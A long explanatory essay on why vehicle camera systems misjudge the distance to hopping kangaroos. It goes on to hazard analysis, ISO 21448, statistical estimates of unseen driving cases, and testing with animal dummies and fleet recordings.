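Tesla's robotaxis must estimate distance from camera images, so the question is more pressing for the company, which hopes to run trials in Australia in 2027. Musk's update is meant to detect animals that are hard to see, which would not by itself correct an error in estimating the distance to an animal in mid-hop.

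## Whether the failure could be predicted

An engineer may expect a system to fail on some animal without knowing why. That is enough to justify keeping a feature out of a country, but to repair the feature, the engineer also has to predict the mechanism, meaning which step goes wrong and in which direction. To decide whether the feature is safe to sell, the engineer also has to predict the size of the failure, meaning how often it will happen and how many metres or seconds will be lost. Volvo's record before 2017 differs for each of these three predictions.

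### What Volvo said beforehand

The earliest forecast was optimistic. According to GoAuto's *Volvo readying roo recognition* (2013), Hakan Abrahamsson, who directed one of Volvo's vehicle lines, said in February 2013 that the company's prototype animal detection system would "of course" detect kangaroos. He said that adapting it to Australian species was simply "about mapping what they look like and calibrating the system".

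Martin Magnusson, the safety engineer who later spoke for the kangaroo project, was more cautious in an interview for CarAdvice's *Volvo Animal Detection*. The article is undated, but it equates "within three years" with "before mid-2016", which puts the interview in about mid-2013. It also describes the XC90 launch of late 2014 as still to come. Clemson University's *Animal Detection System* lists a Volvo video about the feature dated 5 July 2013, which is consistent with this estimate.

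CarAdvice reported that the first version would not help drivers avoid kangaroos, because Volvo had started with the large animals that injure people most. Magnusson thought it was better to release a system "even if it doesn't work completely" than to hold it back. He called kangaroos one of the hardest problems his team faced. He said that pedestrians "keep on the surface", but that the image processing has to account for kangaroos jumping.

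This is close to the fault Pickett described four years later. Magnusson named the condition, an animal leaving the ground, and the part of the system that would have to deal with it. He did not say that the system would misjudge the distance, or that the animal would seem too far away. He may have been thinking of recognition, since much of the interview was about learning the animal's shape.

Volvo's instructions to drivers also excluded hopping kangaroos, though they didn't mention kangaroos by name. *Detection of obstacles with City Safety*, a section of the Volvo Cars owner's manual, stated that the system needed a clear side view of a large animal and "a normal pattern of movement for the animal". The system could not detect large animals that "run or move quickly", animals seen from the front or behind, or small animals such as dogs and cats. The manual page is undated, but the S90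 factsheet of December 2015 had already limited the detection claim to animals standing or moving slowly.

The condition about movement probably came from Volvo's pedestrian detection. *Collision warning system*, part of an earlier Volvo Cars manual, had already required "a normal human pattern of movement" for detecting pedestrians. That requirement is reasonable for separating a pedestrian from a flying plastic bag, Magnusson's example. But hopping is normal for a kangaroo, so a driver cannot tell from the wording whether the system can cope with it.

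Pickett gave evidence to a road safety committee of the New South Wales parliament on 17 June 2016, seven months after the filming at Tidbinbilla and a year before his remarks to the ABC. He never mentions kangaroos or any other animal in the transcript (Parliament of New South Wales, 2016). When members asked him, twice, about the biggest risks of self-driving cars, he spoke of other drivers being distracted by seeing someone reading at the wheel, and of teaching drivers the limits of their vehicles.

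His silence is only weak evidence that Volvo had not yet found the fault, because the inquiry was about driverless cars, Volvo was proposing trials on urban motorways, and nobody asked him about wildlife. The work was not secret either, since a government witness had told the committee that morning about research on recognising kangaroos.

Another government witness, John Wall, described a similar surprise. His team modelled a trial of connected vehicles near Wollongong on one in Michigan, and found that satellite positions could be wrong by 10 metres in mountainous areas. The problem would not have shown up in Michigan, where the land is open and flat. Wall's team ran the trial because it expected local conditions to matter, but it learned the size of the error only from the recordings.

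| Statement | Failure expected? | Mechanism | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrahamsson, February 2013 | No, only calibration | None | None |
| Magnusson, about mid-2013 | Yes | Jumping affects image processing | None |
| S90 factsheet, December 2015 | Yes, for fast animals | None | None |
| Pickett to parliament, June 2016 | Not discussed | None | None |
| Pickett to the ABC, June 2017 | Already observed | Looks farther away in mid-air | None |

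The developers therefore largely knew that they did not know how the system would handle kangaroos. At least one engineer knew that jumping would be part of the difficulty, though the error in estimating distance may still have been a surprise.

### Writing the assumptions down

Magnusson's remark came from an engineer's intuition, but safety engineers also have systematic methods for finding such problems. The chemical industry has used hazard and operability analysis, or HAZOP, since the 1970s. A team divides a plant into parts, lists the quantities that matter in each, such as flow or temperature, and combines every quantity with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For "less flow", the team asks what would reduce the flow and what would happen next.

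Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied this method to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP* (2015). They followed information from the light source through the air to the object, then through the lens and electronics to the software. They divided this chain into seven locations with 52 parameters, such as the position of an object or the transparency of the air. Pairing each parameter with each of 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. At least three of the researchers examined each location independently, then compared results. The work took a year and produced 947 entries.

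Several entries in the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* describe parts of the kangaroo problem:

- An object is in a "forbidden" place, and the software misinterprets the whole scene.
- Objects can float freely, which leaves the software with too many possible positions.
- An object's position changes periodically, and the software fails to match it from one image to the next.
- An object's shape changes faster than expected, and the software does not recognise it.
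- An object looks the same whether it is small and close or large and remote, so the software confuses size with distance.
- An object's shadow is hidden, and the software miscalculates its position.

The list covers computer vision in general, so its entries have to be vague, and none of them mentions that an animal in mid-air will seem farther away than it is. To infer a range error from a "forbidden" place, an analyst must know how the particular system calculates range.

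For a system that uses the ground-contact point, the assumption is that the object touches the ground. The quantity to vary is the height of its lowest point above the road, which the designer expects to be zero. One line of the table, for the guide word "more", might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Location | Object |
| Parameter | Height of the lowest point above the road, d |
| Guide word | More |
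| Meaning | The animal's feet are off the road |
| Consequence | The feet appear closer to the horizon in the image |
| Hazard | The range is too long by a factor of Y/(Y − d), so the car brakes late |
| Acceptable limit | A range error of 10%, reached when d = Y/11 |
| Test | Measure the range error with the feet at several known heights |

The 10% limit is an invented example. With the camera height Y at 1.3 m, the feet can rise about 12 cm before the range error exceeds it. A rise of 9 cm, the minimum for the small red kangaroos that Cavagna and Legramandi measured, would make the range 7% too long, and those animals were in the air for about 60% of each hop. An engineer who filled in this line would therefore have needed only high-school geometry and a measurement of hopping to predict the mechanism and direction of the error, and that it would affect more than half of the images of such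 an animal.

Other guide words give different hazards for the same assumption. "Less" suggests an animal standing in a ditch. If its feet are half a metre below the road surface and it is 35 m away, the rule gives a distance of only 25 m, and the car may brake too early. "No" suggests an animal with no visible contact point, such as the deer in Michigan whose legs were hidden by grass.

Zendel and colleagues also tested whether their list identified real difficulties. Six experts went through the 947 entries for stereo vision and judged 289 of them relevant. They then marked where those hazards occurred in three public sets of test images. KITTI, the set recorded from a car, contained only 76 of the 289, or 26%, so a system could score well on KITTI without being tested on most of the relevant hazards.

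The team ran six stereo methods on the images and counted pixels whose measured shift between the two cameras was wrong by more than two pixels. In all 18 combinations of method and dataset, the error rate was higher in the marked areas than in the whole image, by a factor of 1.05 to 2.23. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the location of the marked areas mattered. The KITTI results were less reliable because true distances were missing for most of the marked pixels. Zendel (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, extended the test to nine methods and five datasets and again found that images with listed hazards tended to be difficult.

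So the checklist can identify places where a vision system will do worse than average. It is unclear how much of this result came from the list and how much from the experts' experience, because there was no comparison with experts who marked difficult areas without the list. An error rate up to 2.23 times the average is also a much vaguer forecast than the formula for a hop.

### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

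Carmakers now have a standard that calls for this kind of analysis, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The older ISO 26262 covers faults such as a broken sensor, but a car can fail to handle a hopping kangaroo even when everything works as designed. ISO 21448 covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies". These can be in the specification, where the designers asked for the wrong behaviour or left out a case, or in performance, where the system cannot do what they asked.

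An insufficiency causes no harm until something in the world, which the standard calls a triggering condition, exposes it. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the vehicle-development standards body ASAM, describes a triggering condition as a specific condition in a driving scenario that starts a reaction in the system and may lead to a hazardous event. In the kangaroo case, the triggering condition is an animal in the air ahead of the car. The insufficiency is a range calculation that needs the animal to be touching the road, and the hazardous behaviour is late braking.

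ISO divides the search for triggering conditions among planning algorithms, sensors and actuators, and foreseeable misuse by the driver. Misuse would include expecting the car to brake for a kangaroo because a brochure says "large animal detection". The developers then judge whether the system's response to each condition is acceptable. If it is not, they can change the system, restrict what it does or hand control to the driver. Volvo's limit to slow-moving animals was such a restriction, though it predated the standard.

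The process works only if somebody thinks of the condition. For conditions nobody has thought of, ASAM says the aim is to show that the likelihood of meeting an unknown and unsafe scenario is sufficiently low, which is a statistical question.

### Predicting accuracy from other networks

Some statistical methods predict how well a network will do on new data without a list of what might go wrong. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many image classifiers' accuracy on familiar data with their accuracy on shifted data. When the two were plotted against each other, the points usually fell close to a straight line. This held for networks of different designs, sizes and training times, and on images including everyday photographs, satellite pictures and wild animals photographed by automatic cameras in new places.

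The line appears when both accuracies are converted to a scale that stretches the values near 0 and 100%. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, A the accuracy on familiar data and B the accuracy on shifted data, then

Φ⁻¹(B) = aΦ⁻¹(A) + b

where a and b depend on the shift. Suppose that for a move from Sweden to Australia a is 1 and b is −0.8. A classifier that is right 90% of the time in Sweden would then be right about 68% of the time in Australia, and one that is right 95% of the time would fall to 80%. Once engineers have measured a few networks in both countries, they can predict the rest from the Swedish scores alone.

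Measuring accuracy in Australia requires labelled pictures, but Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate it without them. They measured how often two networks gave the same answer, whether or not it was right. When accuracy followed a line, agreement between pairs of networks also followed a line, with nearly the same a and b. In the example, one pair might agree on 90% of Swedish pictures and 68% of Australian ones, and another pair on 95% and 80%. These two points determine the line, which predicts that a network with 97% accuracy in Sweden will score about 86% in Australia.

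Volvo had unlabelled footage of this kind after its team filmed at Tidbinbilla, but the method was still seven years away. The method also has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found weaker relationships for some artificially corrupted images and for microscope slides from a new hospital. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found cases where networks that did better on familiar data did worse on shifted data. They argued that earlier studies could miss this because those studies compared too narrow a selection of networks. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, does better than the line predicts, keeping more of its accuracy on unfamiliar photographs than ordinary classifiers with the same score on familiar ones.

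The mid-hop error shows a more basic weakness, which is that networks can agree because they make the same mistake. Suppose ten depth networks all estimate distance from how high an animal's feet are in the picture. If a kangaroo were 35 m away with its feet half a metre off the ground, all ten would put it at about 57 m. An engineer who took their near-perfect agreement as a sign of accuracy would miss the error. (The published method covers labels, so the engineer would also have to define agreement for distances, for example as two estimates within 10% of each other.) The prediction is also an average over all the images, so a few frames of a hopping animal would barely affect it.

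In *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy under Varying Testing Environments?*, Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021) trained networks to use the same internal features both to name the object in a picture and to work out how far the picture had been rotated. The rotation task needs no human labels, because a computer can rotate the pictures itself. Across many altered test sets, accuracy on the two tasks had a correlation above 0.88. A poor rotation score on Australian footage would therefore suggest poor recognition, but it would not show whether the cause was the light, the scrub or the animals' hopping.

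A probe, a simple classifier trained to read one fact from a network's features, can test something more specific, such as whether the network represents an animal's feet as off the road. But a good result can be misleading, because the network may not use what it represents. Zou and Marttinen's probe identified the nearer object much more reliably than the vision-language model did in its answers, so a developer who relied on the probe would have overestimated the model's robustness.

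### Hindsight and the limits of lists

A sceptic could reply that Magnusson's remark looks prophetic only because the jumping caused trouble. Companies say many things about products in development, and it is easy to search the archive afterwards for the one that came true. In 2013, Volvo's public statements included both the engineer Magnusson's warning about jumps and the manager Abrahamsson's promise of calibration, and an outsider could not have told which was right.

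A fairer test of foresight counts all the warnings. Before 2017 Magnusson had mentioned at least five possible difficulties with kangaroos: their shape, their jumping, their young ("perhaps the baby as well"), their small size and their erratic behaviour. Pickett later reported trouble with jumping and changes of shape. Volvo has published nothing about the other three, so they may have been false alarms or real problems that it never discussed. Two out of five is respectable, but five warnings are too few, and these were too vague, to measure anyone's foresight.

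The geometric explanation is less open to the charge of hindsight because its predictions could still turn out false. A camera that uses the contact rule should have the same error with a deer jumping a roadside fence. The error should be much smaller for a camera at the top of a lorry's windscreen, and it should not appear in a range measured directly by lidar. The stereo experiment also partly avoids the charge, since Zendel and colleagues wrote their list first and scored all the marked hazards together, including those that turned out to be harmless.

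The length of the lists is a harder problem. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, a dissertation that grew out of the same work, reports that the checklist has over 1,000 entries, and Zendel and colleagues never considered it final. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns of a "combinatorial explosion" when analysts consider too many deviations or too much detail. A kangaroo in mid-hop, at dusk, partly hidden by grass, already combines three hazards, and the 289 hazards relevant to stereo vision can form 41,616 pairs and almost 4 million groups of three.

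Starting from the system's assumptions keeps the list much shorter than starting from everything that could happen on a road. The contact rule depends on five assumptions: the object touches the road, the software has found its lowest point, the horizon is in the right place, the road is flat and the camera's height is known. Combining these with the seven basic guide words gives 35 lines, which a small team could work through in a day or two. But a short list can still have gaps. Mobileye's list of the main sources of error for this rule left out objects off the ground, perhaps because its patent application was mainly about cars.

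A learned system has no such formula. Van Dijk and de Croon, for example, had to run experiments to discover that MonoDepth relies on a dark edge at the bottom of an obstacle. Even the same training can produce different assumptions. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. The copies were almost equally accurate on the standard test, but their accuracy varied much more on distorted pictures. A weakness found in one copy may therefore be milder or worse in another.

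Guide words can still help with learned systems if engineers apply them to the training data. For Volvo's moose footage, somebody could have written "no animals with their feet off the ground" and searched the recordings to check whether it was true. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) adapts the method to such systems, but still relies on experts to choose the attributes that the guide words modify. The analysis would therefore miss the height of an animal's feet if no expert thought of it.

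Recorded failures can supply some of what experts miss. In a doctoral thesis on ISO 21448, Adee combined expert knowledge with statistical tests on data to discover triggering conditions, and tried the approach on a lidar system for detecting vehicles. The thesis still includes a separate category for complete ignorance, which developers can never rule out for a car driving on open roads. They can try to estimate how much they have missed, but they cannot list the missing conditions.

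## Estimating how much has not been seen

Developers can use their record of past cases, mainly the kinds of case that appear in it only once, to estimate how often new conditions will turn up.

### Kinds seen only once

Missing mass is the total probability of all the kinds of case that have not yet been observed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate it in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, and Good published it in 1953, according to *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014). If s kinds appear exactly once in a record of n observations, then

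estimated missing mass = s/n

Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, interprets this as leaving out one observation at a time. Suppose an engineer removes one animal from a record of 1,000 and checks whether its species appears among the other 999. If it doesn't, that animal would have surprised anyone who had seen only the others. This happens only when its species appears once in the full record, so the share of surprises is s/n.

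Algebra gives the same result. Let p be the probability that an encounter involves a particular species. The species is absent from n − 1 independent encounters with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so, adding up over all species,

expected missing mass after n − 1 encounters = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

expected number of species seen once in n encounters = Σ np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The second sum is n times the first, apart from a negligible difference of one encounter, so dividing the number of species seen once by n gives the right answer on average. This calculation doesn't require knowing how many species exist or how common each one is.

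If a test fleet records 1,000 animal encounters and six species appear exactly once, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about 6/1,000, or 0.6%. At that rate, if the cars sold to customers met 100,000 animals a year, about 600 of those encounters would involve species missing from the test record.

The 0.6% is uncertain. If the number of species seen once varies as counts of rare events usually do, a count of six is consistent with a long-run average of about 2 to 13, which gives a range of roughly 0.2% to 1.3%. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Suresh, 2017) calculates that for the worst-case mixture of species, the average squared error is about 0.61/n, where n is the number of encounters. With 1,000 encounters, the typical error is 2.5 percentage points.

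The estimate is less reliable for small samples. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times, with six different meanings, three of which occur only once. The estimated chance that another answer would have a new meaning is 20%, close to the true 21%, but one more or one fewer meaning seen once would have moved the estimate by almost 7 percentage points. The paper's remedy pulls the estimate towards 50% when kinds seen once heavily influence it.

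A related formula forecasts how many new kinds a larger sample would contain. Good and Toulmin published it in 1956, and *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) illustrates it with the collection of the naturalist Corbet, who had trapped 118 species once and 74 twice. The formula works well for a further sample up to the size of the first, but can become unstable beyond that. For a further sample ten times as large, it multiplies the number of species seen three times by 1,000, so one more or fewer species in that group changes the forecast by 1,000. This instability is a serious limitation for carmakers, because the cars they sell will drive much farther than their test fleets.

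### What counts as a kind

The estimate depends on how finely the engineer divides the cases. If each species is one kind, a single kangaroo standing on the verge means kangaroos count as seen. The record would then give no sign of the mid-hop error, which came from the animal's posture rather than its species. If the engineer also separates the animals by posture, direction and light, many more kinds will appear only once. With 90 such kinds in the same 1,000 encounters, the estimated missing mass rises from 0.6% to 9%.

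Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, showed how strong this effect can be, using recordings from body-worn motion sensors. One dataset had 14 kinds of activity, but 44 when they also considered sensor tilt, and 78 when they added movement intensity. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in kinds with fewer than five examples. Dividing cases finely enough can make almost any dataset look incomplete, so an estimate of missing mass means little without the list of kinds used to calculate it.

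Engineers can also count failures instead of animals. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, suggest treating a failure as new if the fixes already made would not prevent it. By that definition, failures caused by a hopping kangaroo and by a deer jumping a fence are the same kind if one correction to the range calculation fixes both.

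Their method also solves a problem with deciding when to stop testing. A developer who recalculates the Good–Turing estimate every day and stops when it looks low enough will tend to stop on a day when the estimate is low by chance. Their method instead calculates an upper limit that holds with a chosen confidence at every point in the test, so the developer can check it as often as they like. Li and colleagues tried the method on records of AI coding agents, not cars.

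### The rule of three

A simpler calculation applies when a system has not failed at all. If it fails with probability p in each independent trial, it gets through n trials without failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still has a 5% chance of producing such a clean record satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three. If a car brakes correctly for 1,000 animals in a row, its makers can be 95% confident that it fails for less than 0.3% of them. The trials have to be independent, so 1,000 video frames of one deer are closer to one trial than to 1,000.

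In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to whole vehicles in *Driving to Safety*, written for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 deaths and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven. The table shows how far driverless cars would have to travel to support three claims with 95% confidence.

| Claim about the driverless cars | Deaths | Reported crashes |
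|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 51 million miles |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles | 65 million miles |

The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement if it is real. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5, 400 and 500 years to cover the distances in the first column. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone.

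Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, complained that similar work in aerospace from almost a quarter of a century earlier had been overlooked. Another contributor to the discussion accepted the arithmetic but asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years.

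Fleets have grown. At the 4 million miles a week assumed earlier, Waymo's total would have passed 275 million miles around the middle of 2026. But the calculation assumes a constant failure rate, and *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) points out that software updates and changing surroundings can break that assumption. Miles driven with an old software version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

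The table also shows, encouragingly, that crashes are common enough to measure. JHP's *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (2025), a German reliability consultancy's final report on a joint research project, makes this case by comparing Waymo's cars in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers in the same area. It concludes that a proof from road tests is feasible, at least in cities, although the project's partners had initially thought it practically impossible. However, a total crash rate would be unlikely to reveal a fault that affects only one kind of animal.

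### Many surprises, each of them rare

Testing improves a car only if the faults it reveals are the ones that would have caused trouble later. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) used two invented cases to show how this can fail. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its makers test it for a billion miles and fix everything they find. The first case has 100 kinds of surprise, while the second has 100,000, each a thousand times rarer, a pattern known as a heavy tail. The table adds to Koopman's figures the number of kinds each test should reveal, assuming all kinds are equally common.

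| | Short tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Different kinds found | 100 | about 995 |
| Kinds found exactly once | almost certainly none | about 990 |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | probably no surprises left | 1.01 million |

With the short tail, each kind turns up about ten times, and the fixes remove almost all the danger. With the heavy tail, the makers fix almost ten times as many faults, yet the car goes only 1% farther between surprises. Even after a test a hundred times longer, at 100 billion miles, the car would still meet a surprise every 2.7 million miles.

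The makers would not know in advance which case they were in, but they could use the Good–Turing estimate to find out afterwards. In the heavy-tail case, 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only ones of their kind, so about 99% of future surprises will be of a new kind. In the short-tail case, the estimate is close to zero.

Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" when describing the real world, and nobody has published a count that settles whether cars face such a distribution. Ordinary software offers some support for a heavy tail. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation, so fixing one of them makes almost no difference to users.

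If the distribution of triggering conditions has a heavy tail, the search for them under ISO 21448 may never find enough at an affordable cost. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that this could happen even when all the evidence about known hazards favours releasing the car.

The argument is weaker when a fix covers more than the observed case. Koopman himself writes in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that generalising from recorded events to whole classes of unusual situations will help. For example, replacing the ground-contact rule with a direct range measurement would correct the distance estimate for every airborne animal, including those that no test car has met. The proposal in Koopman's *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026) is to have people help the car remotely, because there are too many unusual cases to train on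 them all. That may work for a car that has stopped because it cannot interpret a scene, but not for one that is 1.4 seconds away from a kangaroo.

### Estimates for driving scenarios

Engineers have begun to apply these ideas to traffic scenarios, which are short stretches of traffic such as a car changing lanes in front of another. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used drone recordings of German motorways. A neural network sorted three-second scenes into 64, 128 or 253 categories. The team then assumed one further category with a small probability and simulated how many scenes a dataset would need to include every category at least once, with 95% confidence.

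| Probability of the imagined category | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories | 3/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 | 300,000 |

The last column gives the number of observations needed for a 95% chance of seeing something with probability p, which is about 3/p by the rule of three in reverse. Most of the simulated figures are close to this. They are much higher where some of the known categories are rarer than the imagined one, because the dataset has to include those as well. The training set had 9,841 scenes, enough for only the first figure in the table.

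Roßberg and colleagues balanced the data so that lane changes made up about two thirds of the scenes, split evenly between left and right, so these figures don't describe a real motorway. The network also received only the positions and speeds of vehicles, so a deer running across the road would have appeared in the data only through the drivers' reactions.

JHP and dSPACE, another partner in the project, used a different method. They note the time whenever a test car records a scenario that is not yet in their database, and fit a curve to the falling rate of new ones. In their reliability model, Crow–AMSAA, the number of kinds of scenario found by time t is N = λtᵝ, and the current rate of discovery is βN/t. Suppose a fleet has found 100 kinds in 1,000 hours and β is 0.5. It is finding a new kind every 20 hours. After 4,000 hours it will have found 200 kinds and will still find a new one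 every 40 hours. JHP, which sells reliability consulting and training, presents the result as a quantitative contribution to a safety analysis, not as proof that a car is safe.

Companies have not settled on a method for estimating how much they have not seen. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found that practitioners keep adding scenarios but have no reliable way to tell when they have enough. A review of research for industry, *From Research to Practice* (2026), found only one study on the completeness of testing, and practitioners who liked its approach still did not know what level of coverage to aim for.

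Even complete coverage would not measure the remaining danger, as Zhao and colleagues argue, because a list of tested scenarios does not include how often each occurs or how often the car fails in it. They propose combining the two:

overall failure rate = Σ (share of scenarios of kind i) × (failure rate for kind i)

This lets developers test rare scenarios much more often than they occur and still estimate the danger on the road, if they know the shares.

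### Moose in Sweden and kangaroos in Australia

Kangaroos have a share of zero in the formula for Sweden's overall failure rate, so the rate is the same whether the car detects every kangaroo or none.

All the estimates in this section assume that future cases come from the same source as past ones. Suppose a car meets a million animals in Sweden without a failure, and no species appears only once. The rule of three puts the failure rate below 3 in a million, and the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next animal is a new species is zero. Both can be correct for Sweden, but 84% of the animals in NRMA Insurance's Australian claims are kangaroos, so the first animal the car meets in Australia will probably be of a species it has never seen. More data from Sweden would make the Swedish estimates more precise, but it would not put an upper bound on the failure rate in Australia.

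Li and colleagues state openly that their basic method assumes test cases come from the same distribution as later use, and they extend it to known differences between the two. If moose make up 60% of encounters in the test region and 20% in the region of sale, testers can give each moose encounter a third of its original weight. But reweighting cannot account for an animal that is absent from the test. Pal and colleagues argue that the estimate is useful even without any shift, because developers can use it to find which rare conditions need more data. A robotaxi company that tests and operates in one city comes much closer to meeting the same-distribution assumption than a carmaker that exports a system.

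When developers export a system, they have to start a new count in the new country. By the rule of three, about 300 independent encounters give a 95% chance of including a given species that makes up 1% of the total. If encounters resembled NRMA Insurance's claims, just three would give a 99.6% chance of including a kangaroo. But engineers would find the mid-hop error only if the kangaroo was hopping and they had a second sensor to measure its true distance.

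## Testing with rare and invented cases

A carmaker that can't wait for its test cars to encounter a hopping kangaroo can build a dummy, search its fleet's existing recordings, or create the scene in software.

### Animal dummies and braking tests

The Australasian New Car Assessment Program (ANCAP) rates new cars at up to five stars, and its requirements are stricter than Australian law. In *ANCAP’s Testing of Active Safety Features*, presented at a symposium on wildlife collisions, ANCAP engineer Deylen (2024) listed the program's test targets for automatic braking as a car, a motorcyclist, a bicyclist, and adult and child pedestrians. Deylen added that marsupials' speed, camouflage and nocturnal habits made them "incredibly hard to detect" for current systems, though not impossible.

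UN Regulation 152, which governs automatic braking on new cars in Europe, sets tests for cars, pedestrians and bicycles but none for animals. A rating body that wanted an animal test would also lack an agreed target. Euro NCAP's *Protocol Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* defines its motorcyclist dummy using an ISO standard from a series on test targets. Connected Automated Driving's *Standards List* includes parts of that series published as late as October 2025, but lists the part on animals as still under development. The animal part will be a technical report with research data and guidelines, so it won't set requirements.

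Making a realistic target takes a lot of measurement. According to Deylen, the designers of the pedestrian dummies took their proportions from a worldwide database of human bodies, and gait, step timing and knee and ankle speeds from videos of people walking. The dummies also have to reflect radar as a person does, both standing and moving. Toyota has sponsored similar work on deer with two American universities, described in its *Animal Pre-Collision System PCS Test Scenarios*. Researchers took thousands of radar and lidar measurements, including some of deer standing, feeding, walking and running, according to Michigan Tech Research Institute's *Signature Study for Vehicle-Animal Collision Avoidance (VACA)*. The aim was to develop a test protocol, and Toyota's summary gives no results for any car.

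Companies already sell animal dummies. The 4activeSystems catalogue page *4activeAN* lists a moose 1.92 m tall, two kinds of deer, a wild boar, a dog, and cows standing and lying down, but no kangaroo. Some versions have moving limbs or bodies heated for thermal cameras. The dummies can withstand impacts at up to 50 km/h, depending on the animal, so a car that failed to brake from 100 km/h would hit one at twice its rated speed or more.

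The dummies ride across the road on a flat platform, which keeps their feet at a constant height even if their legs move. To reproduce a hop, a test team would have to lift the dummy, and a post underneath would give the camera a false contact point with the road. Hanging the dummy from above avoids this. The driver can stop well short of it, because the test compares the camera's distance estimate with a lidar measurement.

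Few independent results are available on how well automatic braking works for animals. In 2020 the German motoring club ADAC drove two cars with automatic braking, a VW T-Cross and a Mitsubishi Eclipse Cross, towards a wild-boar dummy crossing the road. Neither avoided the impact, although in some situations the driver got a warning and braking support, according to Auto-Medienportal's *ADAC testet Notbremsassistenten mit 180-Kilo-Keiler*. The makers had optimised these systems only for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so the partial response suggests that detection does not depend entirely on how the system labels an object. The article gives no test speeds, and two models from 2020 are a poor guide to cars on sale now. ADAC also tried a Peugeot 508's infrared night-vision system, which performed convincingly in the dark, but makers sold such systems mainly as an expensive option.

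Carmakers know in advance what a rating test will contain. ANCAP's *Protocol Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2025), which applies from 2026 to 2028, also encourages them to watch how the testers set up the car. This openness is fair to carmakers, and publishing a kangaroo test would probably lead them to improve kangaroo detection. But the test would not measure how well a car responds to an animal its makers had not prepared for.

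### Searching a fleet's recordings

A large fleet has already recorded many rare events, but they have to be found in the recordings. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset that Waymo built from 6.4 million miles of driving. Automatic rules picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that, roughly 0.03% of the original distance. The resulting dataset contains 4,021 segments of unusual driving, each 20 seconds long.

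Animals on the road are in a category called "Foreign Object Debris", which also includes furniture, broken glass, floods and roadside fires. It is one of the three largest of the 11 categories, but we cannot tell from its size how many animals the dataset contains.

The search rules relied on labels that Waymo's own software had produced for objects and their movements. If the software missed an animal completely, the rules could find the scene only if the animal affected something else, such as the car's path. Xu and colleagues partly addressed this by choosing some scenes by hand and using Google's Gemini model to search for particular objects. Such a search is still likely to find more of the animals that the software handled well than those it missed.

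The benchmark scores a driving model's planned path, because scoring collisions would require the exact positions of things like a flock of birds. Human raters score each of three possible paths from 0 to 10, and the model receives the score of a path it follows closely. At speeds above 11 m/s, "closely" means within 4 m along the road after three seconds and within 7.2 m after five.

That tolerance can hide a range error. Suppose that in the best path, a car travelling at 25 m/s brakes at 7 m/s² for a kangaroo. A model that started braking 0.19 seconds late would be 3.9 m farther ahead after three seconds and would stop almost 5 m too far ahead, yet it could still get full marks. A path far from all three rated ones gets 4 out of 10, even if it would hit the animal.

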